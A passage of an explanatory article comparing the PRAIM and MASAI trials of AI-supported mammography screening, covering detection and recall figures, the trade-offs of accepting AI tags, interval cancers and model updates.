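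PRAIM also doesn't show how much work the tags save. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert. Normal scans are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group.

### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided self-selection by assigning women at random after their scans. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. The AI system, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. In the AI group, one radiologist read each scan scored below 10, and two read each scan scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

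In MASAI, the model's score determines how many people read a scan, but a radiologist always decides whether to recall the woman. Fully accepting the model's recommendation would have removed that radiologist too, so MASAI is not an accept-or-defer policy in the strict sense.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report these results.

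| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while the number of readings fell by 44.2%. That number couldn't have fallen by much more than half, because someone still had to read every scan.

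Removing a reader is unlikely to have caused the rise in detection, since a second reader normally finds a few extra cancers. The more likely cause is that radiologists knew each scan's risk score as they read it and, for scores of 8 to 10, could also turn on marks over suspicious areas. The trial tested these aids together with the rule for assigning readers, so the extra cancers are not evidence that the rule improves detection.

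Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they showed radiologists the scores in order to influence their decisions. They hoped that low scores would lead to fewer false alarms and high scores to fewer missed cancers. PRAIM's alert stays hidden until the radiologist has made her own decision, which is meant to limit automation bias. Neither study compared the two approaches.

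The radiologists had instructions to recall women whose scans were in roughly the top 1% for risk, except for obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. The results may therefore depend on the radiologists' judgment. All 16 worked at one centre, most had more than five years' experience, and the programme recalls few women by international standards.

### What full acceptance would have cost

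The records from both studies suggest what would have happened if nobody had read the low-scoring scans. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans had a normal tag and found 20 cancers. Accepting every tag would have missed those cancers and spared 1,885 healthy women a recall, or about 94 for each cancer missed.

Accepting all the normal tags would have saved one reader about 1,680 hours, at the average of 39 seconds for each of the 154,891 tagged scans. Reading those scans would take 84 hours for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that accepting all the normal tags, with the alerts still in place, would have kept detection 16.7% above the control group's rate and reduced recalls by 15.0%.

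However, the figure of 20 cancers may be too low. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI software to report, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the system rated normal. That is nearly twice the rate in the AI group, where they would have found about 36 cancers at the control group's rate. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but the numbers are small and the groups weren't randomly assigned, so this is only a warning sign.

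Lång and colleagues report MASAI's results by risk score for the first 39,996 women in the AI-supported group. Of these women, 76% had scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists recalled 259 of the women with those scores and found 6 of the whole group's 244 cancers among them. Accepting these scores as "healthy" would have avoided about 42 false alarms for each cancer missed.

Whether either change would be worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. If a missed cancer is 60 times as bad, and reading time is ignored, accepting the low scores would be worthwhile in PRAIM but not in MASAI. The Swedish programme would gain less because it already raises fewer false alarms. Some Swedish recalls also followed symptoms women reported, such as a lump, which a model given only the scan can't take into account.

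Accepting the high scores would also have had a downside. If MASAI had automatically recalled every woman whose score was in the top 1% or so, it would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that radiologists made.

### Cancers that appear later

When a programme clears a woman, nobody knows yet whether that was right. Some errors emerge as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. The length of follow-up can therefore greatly change a reader's measured performance. In the British study of Google's system, which followed women for 39 months, the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7% and the AI's was 54.1%. The German radiologist's sensitivity was much higher, at 87.2%, partly because that study left out interval cancers.

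MASAI's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

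The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of at most 20%, so the result meets their standard for being no worse. It doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a substantial fall and a modest rise.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But the higher sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Counting both types, there were 420 known cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar.

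Chance may explain part of that difference. The rest would be cancers that were also present in the control group but had not yet been detected. Finding such cancers early could save lives if they would have become dangerous, but it would lead to needless treatment if they would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, and most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones. Results from later screening rounds would help settle the question.

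PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected pointed to real cancers. Radiologists can't learn this from daily work either, much like the physicians in the earlier drug experiment.

By the time such results arrive, the model may have changed. Vara updated PRAIM's AI models three times during the study. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on past scans. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before. Testing the update only on cancers that radiologists had already found would show a clear improvement, but under MASAI's rule more than half of the interval cancers would still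 get only one reader.
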